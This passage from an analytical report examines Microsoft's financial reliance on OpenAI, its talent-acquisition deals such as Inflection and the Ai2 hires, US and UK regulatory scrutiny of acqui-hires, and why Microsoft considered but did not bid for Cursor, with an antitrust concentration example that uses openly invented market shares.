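- The two amounts may not cover the same things. The $24.1 billion includes a cut of what people pay for ChatGPT, and perhaps rent for ordinary storage and processors. Microsoft may not count all of this as AI revenue. If $4 billion of it belongs outside the $34 billion total, the share falls to 58%.
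- The year's average is already old. Revenue from OpenAI has since risen to $10 billion a quarter, and the share may have moved in either direction, depending on how fast the rest of the AI business grew.

I think the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show that OpenAI pays for more than half of Microsoft's AI business.

 

The 70% counts what OpenAI pays Microsoft, so it is also a poor measure of how much Microsoft relies on OpenAI as a supplier, despite the "entirely" in Corden's headline. The remaining 30%, about $10 billion a year, comes from other customers who buy Microsoft's AI products, and many of those products run on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could therefore lose more than 70% of its AI revenue. A startup's technology could protect only some of the $10 billion from other customers.

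That part of the business is already becoming more varied. Foundry, the Azure service through which businesses buy models, more than tripled its revenue in the year to September 2026, according to AlphaSense. Its revenue from open-source models rose tenfold, and five times as many customers were building agents with more than one model. Microsoft did not give the starting amounts, so the tenfold rise may have started from a very small amount.

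### Contracts for future years

Microsoft also reports its commercial remaining performance obligation, the revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet earned. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that this backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier.

OpenAI accounts for most of the jump in Microsoft's backlog. The growth rate implies the backlog was about $391 billion in September 2025. By December it had risen by $234 billion to $625 billion, and in those three months OpenAI committed to another $250 billion of Azure services. Tunguz, in *281b from one customer*, quotes Microsoft as saying OpenAI made up "approximately 45%" of the December total, which comes to $281 billion.

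The share has probably fallen a little since. If OpenAI used up $20 billion to $25 billion of its commitment by September and signed nothing new, it would account for about 38% of the $677 billion. But AlphaSense reports that Microsoft signed a large Azure commitment in the September quarter. If the customer was OpenAI, the share would be higher.

Analysts asked about this concentration on the January 2026 earnings call. Microsoft replied that OpenAI had signed a multi-year contract and that the other 55% of the backlog, which had grown by 28%, came from many industries and regions, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Microsoft also said customers had already reserved most of the chips it was buying, often for the chips' whole useful life.

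This is a good answer to the worry that Microsoft is building data centres nobody has ordered, but is less reassuring about whether OpenAI can pay. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI over the same three months. OpenAI's bills from Microsoft alone were therefore about as large as its total revenue, and it needs investors' money to cover its other costs.

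At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and running for up to 20 years, according to its annual report. Its backlog of customer contracts had an average duration of only 2.3 years. Not all of the leased buildings are for OpenAI, and while demand exceeds supply Microsoft could rent much of the space to others. But a crisis at OpenAI might well come when other AI companies were also cutting back, which would make replacement tenants harder to find.

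### What the stake does to Microsoft's profit

Microsoft's stake of about 25% in OpenAI affects its profit separately from OpenAI's payments. Microsoft uses the equity method, the usual accounting for a large stake that does not bring control. Each quarter, it makes a non-cash adjustment to its own profit, adding its share of OpenAI's profit or subtracting its share of OpenAI's loss.

| Quarter ending | Effect on Microsoft's net income |
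|---|---|
| September 2025 | −$3.09 billion |
| December 2025 | +$7.58 billion |
| March 2026 | −$0.01 billion |
| June 2026 | About +$0.5 billion |
| September 2026 | +$0.21 billion |

Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* suggested that the $3.1 billion loss in the first row meant OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months. That well-known estimate matches $3.1 billion divided by 27%, the stake Microsoft received in the October agreement, after the quarter had ended. Microsoft's earlier stake was larger, which would lower the estimate. But the $3.1 billion is Microsoft's loss after tax, and using the amount before tax would raise it.

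The large gain in December came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation. Microsoft's percentage stake fell, but new money had increased OpenAI's assets, and accounting rules treat this much like selling part of a stake at a profit. Microsoft calls this a dilution gain and says it was the main reason for a pre-tax gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two years before.

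In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI contributed only $207 million, or about 0.6%, of its $36.6 billion net income. Since OpenAI was still losing billions, further dilution gains probably offset Microsoft's share of the losses. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic has recently contributed more to earnings. In the June quarter it added 33 cents to earnings per share, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), while OpenAI added 7 cents, according to Microsoft's own results.

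The stake is also small on Microsoft's books. The company's equity-method investments totaled $12 billion at the end of June, so writing off the entire OpenAI stake would cost at most about a third of one quarter's profit. Shareholders would lose far more, because they value the stake at its market price and count on OpenAI's payments.

Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on those payments, as *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) points out. Renting out machines is expensive because Microsoft must buy the chips and pay for power, but the revenue share costs almost nothing to collect.

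### The revenue share and its cap

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. On third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, that comes to:

20% × $10 billion = $2 billion

If this $2 billion is part of the $10 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI, the other $8 billion or so was mostly rent for computing. At that pace, OpenAI would need almost eight years to spend $250 billion on Azure, so the commitment makes sense only if both companies expect OpenAI to use Azure much more.

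The payments end in 2030, or earlier if they reach the reported cap of $38 billion. At $2 billion a quarter, OpenAI would pay $36 billion between July 2026 and the end of 2030 and never reach the cap. It matters only if OpenAI grows:

| Growth in OpenAI's revenue per year | When payments reach $38 billion |
|---|---|
| None | Not before the end of 2030 |
| 25% | Late 2029 |
| 50% | Early 2029 |
| 100% | Third quarter of 2028 |

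These dates assume smooth growth from $10 billion a quarter and count payments only from July 2026. If earlier payments also count towards the cap, OpenAI would reach it somewhat sooner. The Information estimated that uncapped payments could have come to $135 billion through 2030. That implies growth of roughly two-thirds a year, and at that rate OpenAI would reach the cap around the end of 2028.

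The cap therefore costs Microsoft most if OpenAI does well. At 50% annual growth, the payments would reach about $5.5 billion a quarter, nearly all of it profit, before stopping in early 2029. Microsoft would still collect rent from OpenAI, on which it earns less, and would still own its stake in the company.

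## Ways to acquire AI researchers and technology

Buying a startup could help Microsoft only by improving its models. Microsoft already has the money and many of the computers to build better ones, so it needs startups that offer something it can't buy from a supplier.

### What a startup brings

The most valuable part of an AI startup is usually a team of researchers who have trained models together. They have to agree on which text to use, how to divide the work among thousands of chips and when to abandon a run that is going badly. A team that has done this before makes fewer expensive mistakes. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator, reached a similar view in 2024 after studying Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* places the development team "at the core of any business" that builds such models, because the technology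 soon goes out of date without further work.

A startup may also have a technical method that larger companies have not tried, as Inception does. Buyers usually want the inventors as well as the method, because a published paper rarely includes everything they tried that failed.

Some startups have a popular product, such as Cursor's coding assistant. Its users bring in revenue, and records of their use can improve the next model. For example, if a programmer accepts one suggestion and rewrites another, the startup can train a model to write more like the accepted one. Microsoft needs new users less than most buyers do, because it can offer any new model to people who already use Office, Windows and GitHub.

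Few startups have much compute, and most rent what they use, often from Microsoft or one of its competitors. Researchers who can't get enough have a good reason to leave. Bill Hilf chairs the board of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that lost at least ten people to Microsoft. GeekWire quoted him as saying it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft therefore has to find chips for each team it takes on.

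### Four kinds of deal

Microsoft has used all of these methods:

| Method | What the buyer gets | Speed | US merger review | Example of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the company | Staff, technology, product, customers and records, along with any debts and lawsuits | About two months for SpaceX and Cursor, once SpaceX had decided to buy | Companies must report most deals above $133.9 million before closing | $60 billion for Cursor |
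| Licence-and-hire deal | Most of the important staff, and a right to use the technology | Can take effect on the day of the announcement | Companies usually do not report it, but regulators can still investigate | $650 million for Inflection |
| Minority stake through a fund | A small shareholding and a relationship with the founders, but no staff | Weeks | Usually none for a small stake | A part of Inception's $50 million round, for Microsoft's fund M12 |
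| Hiring individuals | People and their skills, but no right to their old employer's secrets | Weeks | Usually none | Salaries, bonuses and shares |

The reporting rule comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department examine a large merger before it closes and try to block it. The current threshold dates from February 2026, according to the law firm Torys' overview, *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).

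Buying a whole startup can draw regulatory scrutiny even when the two companies are in different businesses. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give the chipmaker control of a key distribution point for AI. Very small purchases attract less attention. In August, OpenAI bought NextSlide, a presentation startup about a year old, for the office suite it is building inside ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*. The suite would compete with PowerPoint, which is owned by Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

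In a licence-and-hire deal, which lawyers call a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer offers jobs to the founders and most of their team. It also pays the startup for a non-exclusive licence, so its new employees can keep using their old code and methods. The startup can pass the fee on to its investors. It still owns the technology but has hardly anyone left to develop it, and Torys calls the remaining company "effectively a shell". Since the startup may license the same technology to others, the buyer can argue that it has not taken over the business.

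The saving from licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff, rather than buying the whole company, varies a lot. In 2025 OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for $3 billion. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have required it to share information about Windsurf's product, and Windsurf's leaders objected. Microsoft refused to make an exception because Windsurf competed with its own coding tools, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. Google then hired some of Windsurf's top staff and agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence, which was 80% of what OpenAI had planned to pay for the whole company.

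A minority stake gives a buyer the least access to a startup's researchers and technology. M12's investment in Inception may have given Microsoft an early look at the startup's progress, but a fund does not normally gain the right to use a company's technology. Microsoft got OpenAI's models only because its far larger investment came with a licence. Regulators can also examine large stakes. The FTC opened an inquiry into the OpenAI partnership in January 2024, and the CMA decided in March 2025, in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law.

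### The Inflection deal

Microsoft AI grew out of a licence-and-hire deal. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Fortune (2024) reported that the announcement called the move an "organizational update" and mentioned only "several members" of their team. The CMA later found that Microsoft had hired almost all of the team.

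Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million to license its models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the staff Microsoft hired, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. Inflection used the money to pay its investors. GZERO Media described Inflection as a $4 billion startup, so the payments came to about 16% of that value. The total cost was higher because Microsoft also had to pay the people it hired.

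Microsoft had tried something similar in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Nadella offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, but Altman returned to OpenAI. Fortune wrote that it was "impossible to imagine" that Microsoft could have bought Inflection outright without a challenge from regulators.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened an inquiry into the deal anyway in July 2024, four months after the staff had moved. The CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the companies are large enough in Britain. Microsoft had not bought a company, but the CMA reasoned that an enterprise is a set of business activities, which a group of employees can carry with them. Inflection's team had continued its plans for consumer products at Microsoft, with access to its old technology. The CMA therefore classed the deal as a merger, and added that hiring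 a team with the relevant know-how might count as one even without a technology licence.

The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business when deciding whether the deal was large enough to review, reasoning that the 2019 investment let Microsoft influence OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT and Pi together brought Microsoft's share of British visits to chatbots above 25%, with Pi adding between zero and five percentage points. Microsoft's own chatbot was much less popular than ChatGPT, so the CMA may well have been able to review the deal only because of Microsoft's tie to OpenAI.

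The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Pi had very few users and had struggled to keep them. Competitors did not regard it as a threat and could easily have copied its best features, such as its attention to users' emotions. None of the businesses that had considered Inflection's model saw anything that made it more attractive than established rivals' models.

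If Inflection's products were that weak, Microsoft probably paid most of the $650 million for the people and for the freedom to let them continue their work. The CMA would have been less likely to clear a similar deal with a startup that had a popular product.

### What US regulators have done since

Amazon copied this type of deal in June 2024, when it hired the founders of the startup Adept and about 66% of its employees. Google made a similar deal with Character AI, and Nvidia made one with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. By early 2026, the amounts paid in these deals had grown large enough to worry American regulators.

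FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned in January that the agency could examine these deals even if the companies had not reported them, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A day later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to examine" whether the deals were meant to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal also asked the FTC and the Justice Department to look into the deals.

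The companies' motive matters because structuring a deal to avoid the reporting requirement violates the HSR rules, according to the American Action Forum. In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said that these deals appeared to have no purpose other than avoiding the requirement (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The agency asked for public comments on the deals that same month, the law firm A&O Shearman reported, so it may change the rules.

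Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had got better at finding out about such deals early, which matters because regulators find it hard to undo a deal after the staff have moved. He also promised "a fair shake" to companies that reported their mergers, and told companies to stop looking for clever ways around the law. Meador raised a further concern that a large company might hire researchers mainly to keep them away from its rivals.

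The Justice Department has pursued Nvidia's deal with Groq further than other such deals. In December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives the price as $17 billion, though other reports gave $20 billion. The department is investigating whether the companies structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust review, and could seek fines (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It would have to show that the deal worked as a merger, even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc thinks this could be hard to prove, and reports that an order to undo the deal is unlikely.

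Microsoft could still get a team quickly with a deal like its Inflection one, but it would have to expect an investigation afterwards. The Justice Department was still looking into Nvidia's deal with Groq nine months after Nvidia announced it. A full purchase takes longer to close but leaves less doubt once regulators have reviewed it.

### How Microsoft built its Superintelligence team

For its first year and a half, Suleyman's division worked on smaller language models and on models for images and voice, because the OpenAI contract kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI. When the contract changed, he formed the Superintelligence team. Simonyan, by then Microsoft AI's chief scientist, joined it with other senior researchers, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. Suleyman said he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities", and that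 the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

The Inflection staff Microsoft had in November 2025 were evidently not enough. By March 2026, it had also recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, GeekWire reported.

In March 2026 Nadella reorganised the work on Copilot into four parts: the Copilot experience, the platform beneath it, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses, while Suleyman kept the models. Suleyman wrote that the new structure would let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver "world-class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*.

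A week later, news broke of his most important hires since Inflection. Ali Farhadi had just left as head of Ai2, which Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Sophie Lebrecht, who had run Ai2's operations, and two research leaders joined Microsoft with him. Hanna Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo, Ai2's main family of language models, and Ranjay Krishna had led Molmo, its models for images and text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington.

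More people followed, and GeekWire later counted at least ten. Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski were all former Ai2 researchers, and the group included the core of the OLMo team. Microsoft said they were working on the Superintelligence team's main mission and on post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

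Ai2 publishes its models' parameters, training data and code, so any company could already have copied OLMo, and Microsoft had no need to license anything. By hiring OLMo's developers, Microsoft got people who know why they made each choice and who had learned to train good models on a small budget, a skill that is useful even at Microsoft. However, none of them had trained a frontier-size model at Ai2, which could not afford to.

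A change in Ai2's funding also helped Microsoft recruit its researchers. The institute's main source of money is now a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had asked for, the Fund for Science and Technology. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building new models. This gave researchers who wanted to build large models a reason to look for jobs elsewhere. Microsoft may find it harder to recruit another group like this one.

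In August Farhadi, by then head of the Superintelligence team, told GeekWire that AI companies would increasingly compete on cost and reliability, and that narrower models work better than bigger ones for much business work. These views are natural for someone from Ai2 and fit the specialised models his team has released, but they are harder to reconcile with Suleyman's aim of matching the largest laboratories.

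### Microsoft's other deals

Microsoft also took on several smaller teams around this time:

| Date | Startup | Form of deal | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pi Labs | Purchase | The founders and their team |
| January 2026 | Osmos | Purchase | Software that prepares data for analysis |
| January 2026 | Robin AI | Hiring | At least 18 legal-technology staff, some of them for Word |
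| March 2026 | Cove | Hiring of the team | Developers of AI tools for working together |
| April 2026 | Fintool | Purchase | An AI assistant for financial research |

Pi Labs' founders, David Karam and Achint Srivastava, joined Microsoft, but the announcement did not include what they would build, according to the deal database VectorShift. Pi Labs is unrelated to Inflection's Pi chatbot. Microsoft also hired Robin AI's former chief technology officer to work on Word when Robin AI was already in difficulty, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026). It hired the team behind Cove too, and Cove's product shut down on 1 April, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Hires Team Behind Sequoia-Backed AI Startup Cove*.

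Most of these deals help Microsoft improve its applications and services but do little to help it find a frontier model. For example, a team that builds legal software on top of a language model still depends on that model.

Fintool was still the newest entry in Microsoft's *Acquisition History* in early September 2026, almost four months after Reuters reported the search for startups. However, the list is a poor guide to whom Microsoft has hired. It has no entries between January 2023 and December 2025, so it omits Inflection, the most important AI team Microsoft has acquired. It also omits Cove.

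### What researchers cost, and whether they stay

The best-known figures for researchers' pay come from Meta's recruiting in 2025. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though he had an interest in making a rival look desperate. That summer, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked on Molmo at Ai2, about $250 million over four years. These were extreme cases, and Microsoft does not publish what it pays its Superintelligence team.

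The pay packages offered to individual AI researchers help explain the price of small startups. Ten researchers at $250 million each would cost $2.5 billion, slightly more than Google paid in the Windsurf deal. Even at a tenth of that rate, a team of 40 would cost $1 billion. A high price for a startup with few sales may seem reasonable to a buyer that would otherwise have to recruit each researcher separately.

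But buying a startup does not secure its researchers for long. Apple bought Farhadi's earlier startup, Xnor.ai, in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and by July 2023 he had left to run Ai2. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left the startup Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI in 2026 and had moved to Meta by August. Microsoft has also lost its president of AI platform to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

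Microsoft also lost researchers when it tried to move them within the company. When the roughly fifty-person AI Frontiers lab joined Suleyman's division, its leader, John Langford, left with several founding researchers, according to *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research* (O'Shei, 2026). Langford preferred to look for better designs rather than scale up existing ones, and argued that some new designs could halve the compute needed for the same ability. Microsoft Research told EconoTimes that the lab's work would continue.

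Microsoft may be right that adding compute is the surer way to build a frontier model by 2027, and Langford's account is only one side of the dispute. But his account makes a startup with an unusual method seem a less natural acquisition, since its researchers might soon have the same disagreement with Microsoft AI.

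## Why Microsoft looked at Cursor and did not bid

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and editing code. Its maker is Anysphere, a San Francisco startup that most people also call Cursor. Anysphere built Cursor from Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free Microsoft editor whose open-source code anyone may copy and develop separately. Anysphere rebuilt its copy around AI features, according to *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026). In spring 2026, Microsoft was therefore thinking of buying a company whose product was based on Microsoft's own software.

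When a developer asks Cursor to fix a bug, for example, it sends the request and the relevant code to a language model, then displays the model's proposed changes. Developers can choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2025 Anysphere added its own coding model, Composer, which it trained on data from its users.

### Cursor's size and its competitors

In April 2026 Cursor had more than 1 million daily users and a revenue run rate of about $2 billion, Granda reported. Later figures are higher but don't all measure the same thing. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reported that company data Reuters obtained in June put revenue from business customers alone at $2.6 billion a year. That month Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, gave a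 total of $4 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates that Cursor's revenue grew from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May, which would mean it was doubling about every three months.

Quartz (2026) reported that investors had valued Cursor at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $29.3 billion that November. By April 2026 Cursor was raising another $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, and Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Thrive Capital planned to take part.

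Its main competitors were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The revenue figures for Claude Code and Codex come from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, and Quartz gives the subscriber count for Copilot:

| Assistant | Owner in April 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | $2.5 billion annualised revenue in February 2026 |
| Cursor | Anysphere | About $2 billion in April 2026 |
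| Codex | OpenAI | $1 billion in January 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 4.7 million paying subscribers in early 2026, up 75% in a year |

These figures don't include Copilot's revenue. If its subscribers paid an average of $15 a month, which is only a guess, it was making about $850 million a year. Copilot was growing quickly by most standards, but more slowly than its newer competitors. CNBC called Cursor the dominant product in the market, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's estimates that Claude Code passed Cursor in late 2025.

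Developers were also changing how they used AI. Early assistants suggested code inside an editor while a person typed. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, runs in the terminal, a window for typed commands, and can carry out a whole programming task by itself. Developers who hand over whole tasks spend less time in an editor, so this threatened Cursor's main product, a code editor. Sacra reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

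Cursor was also buying models from companies that competed for its customers. Anthropic can run Claude Code at the cost of the computing, while Cursor has to pay Anthropic's price for the same model and add a margin. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* describes a risk that the model developers would reduce Cursor to a thin layer over their own tools. Lazarus writes that by early 2026 Silicon Valley was already "writing the AI coding startup's obituary", even as Cursor's sales soared.

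### What CNBC and Reuters reported

On 21 April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. CNBC then reported that Microsoft had considered buying the startup before SpaceX's deal but decided not to make a formal bid. Its two sources stayed anonymous because the discussions were private, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explored buying Cursor before SpaceX lined up a $60 billion deal* (2026). Only one of them described the decision not to bid, according to Neowin's *Microsoft almost fought SpaceX for Cursor*. Neither Microsoft nor Cursor gave CNBC a comment.

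The summaries of CNBC's report give no reason for Microsoft not bidding. Neowin guessed that Microsoft might have expected trouble with regulators, or that SpaceX might have made a better offer. Three weeks later, Reuters cited three people who said Microsoft had backed away because of internal concerns about regulators.

The two reports are compatible. Reuters had more sources and was the first to attribute the regulatory explanation to people with knowledge of the matter. But some of its sources may also have spoken to CNBC, so fewer than six people could be behind the story.

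Neither report establishes how far Microsoft got with Cursor. It may have negotiated with the founders, or a few executives may have studied the idea and dropped it. The price Microsoft had in mind and the legal advice it received are unknown. Reuters described a fear inside the company, and there is no evidence that Microsoft consulted a regulator.

It is also unclear whether Cursor would have accepted an offer. It had turned down two approaches from OpenAI because its leaders wanted to stay independent, according to a Tipranks report that Quartz cites. According to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, Cursor had given SpaceX an exclusive option by 19 April. If Microsoft walked away shortly before the SpaceX deal, as Reuters reported, it did so while Cursor was weighing at least two other offers of support, from SpaceX and from the investors in its funding round.

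### How US merger review would have worked

Under the HSR Act, Microsoft and Cursor would have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days before closing. If whichever agency handled the case needed more time, it could have issued a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that often takes companies months to answer. After complying, the companies would have had to wait about another 30 days.

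The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To apply this test, the agency first has to define a market. It usually imagines that one company controls a group of products and asks whether that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the agency adds those products to the group and asks again.

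Developers can easily switch between Cursor and VS Code with Copilot because Cursor is a modified copy of VS Code, so the editor stays familiar. Antitrust investigators would also have read Microsoft's internal documents, and any that described Cursor as the main threat to Copilot would have hurt Microsoft's case. Microsoft could have replied that developers were already leaving both editors for Claude Code and Codex, and that the market should include those products and perhaps general chatbots.

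#### Measuring concentration

The agency would next have calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). This is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percentage points, so one company with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by:

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

The shares below are invented. They show the same purchase under a narrow and a wide definition of the market.

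| Invented shares | Coding assistants only | All AI tools for writing code, including chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 25% |
| Cursor | 30% | 10% |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 25% |
| Google | None | 12% |
| Others | One company with 5% | Twenty companies with 1% each |
| HHI before the purchase | 2,600 | 1,578 |
| Increase | 2 × 30 × 15 = 900 | 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 |
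| HHI after the purchase | 3,500 | 1,738 |
| Microsoft's new share | 45% | 18% |

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. They presume the same if the increase is more than 100 and the merged company has over 30% of the market. Microsoft's purchase would easily meet both tests in the narrow market but neither in the wide one. Based on the rough revenue figures for the four real products, including the guess for Copilot, the purchase would raise the index by about 840, close to the increase in the narrow example.

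Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could have made the antitrust problem worse. Britain's merger regulator had already counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business when it reviewed the Inflection deal. If a regulator counted Codex the same way, buying Cursor would raise Microsoft's share of the narrow market from 30% to 60%. A US agency might not go that far, because Microsoft owns only about a quarter of OpenAI and the two companies compete, but it would probably ask about the connection.

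The companies can present evidence against a presumption. Microsoft's best argument would have been that shares in this market change quickly, so even a large share would not let it raise prices. Claude Code, for example, passed Cursor within about a year of launching. The agency could have answered that Microsoft also controls VS Code and GitHub, where many developers store their code, and could hinder competing assistants that rely on either.

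#### Remedies and delay

Companies can sometimes save a merger by selling the part that overlaps. Here, Microsoft would have had to sell either the startup it had just bought or Copilot's coding business, which is closely tied to GitHub and VS Code. It could instead have promised to keep offering competitors' models in Cursor and to treat other editors fairly, but US regulators usually prefer a sale because they would have to police such promises for years. Without an agreement, regulators would have had to ask a court to stop the purchase.

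Microsoft knew how long a regulatory review could take. It announced its $68.7 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it 21 months later, after beating the FTC in court and changing the deal to satisfy British regulators. If a Cursor deal announced in April 2026 had taken as long, it would have closed in January 2028, after the year in which Microsoft wants to have its own frontier model. Adobe's attempt to buy Figma, a fast-growing competitor in design software, may be a closer comparison. Adobe abandoned that $20 billion deal in December 2023, after 15 months, and paid Figma $1 billion after European and British regulators objected.

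A delay would have been especially damaging to a company like Cursor. Microsoft could not have combined the two teams or taken control of Cursor's plans until the deal closed, and in a market where revenue can double in three months, developers might have abandoned the product by then. A deal to license Cursor's technology and hire its staff would have been quicker, but such deals normally leave behind the product and customers, which made up most of Cursor's value.

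SpaceX had a much easier case. Its Grok models lagged behind competitors' at writing code, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026). If SpaceX had held 1% of the narrow market in the example, buying Cursor would have raised the index by only 60. The purchase went through two months after the binding agreement, so regulators had no general objection to a large company buying Cursor. But that is weak evidence of how they would have treated Microsoft, which owned a leading competitor.

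### Price, overlap and other companies' models

Microsoft could have afforded $60 billion, less than two quarters of its recent profits, but the price was high for a startup whose long-term position was in doubt. It was 30 times Cursor's revenue run rate in April, by Granda's figures, or 15 times the $4 billion reported later. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, called a multiple of 20 to 30 "immense" and noted that Cursor's profits were not public.

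SpaceX was also about to pay with unusually valuable shares. It listed on 12 June at $135 a share, and by the following Monday the price was $192.46. That rise added about $740 billion to its market value, more than twelve times the price of Cursor. Microsoft can also pay in shares, but it had no comparable gain, and any cash it spent on Cursor would be unavailable for data centres.

Overlap with Copilot was a business problem as well as a legal one. Microsoft would have paid for many developers it could already reach through VS Code and GitHub, then had to support two similar products or push Cursor's users onto Copilot. Windows Central argued that this made Cursor "more of a curiosity than a necessity." That probably understates Microsoft's interest, since by CNBC's account Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor were all ahead of it in coding. Buying Cursor would have removed one competitor and brought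 in a team that had built a more popular product.

Cursor would also have been an odd purchase for a company trying to rely less on outside models. Its users liked being able to choose Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and Microsoft would have had to pay for that usage. Granda considers this choice of models Cursor's strongest protection against competitors, and warns that an owner who pushes its own model could drive users away. Microsoft would have faced that risk if it had pushed its MAI models.

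Cursor could have offered Microsoft's researchers its records of developers at work. Code is good training material because a computer can test whether it works, and Cursor's team had already learned to turn those records into a model, Composer. This could have helped Microsoft with coding, one of the most valuable uses of AI, but Composer is specialised, and Microsoft would still have had to train a general model.

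Cursor mainly needed compute. It had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, according to *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026), but it told users that its training efforts had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had plenty of compute at its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, and in May it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. Microsoft also had a large supply, but its customers already wanted more than it could provide.

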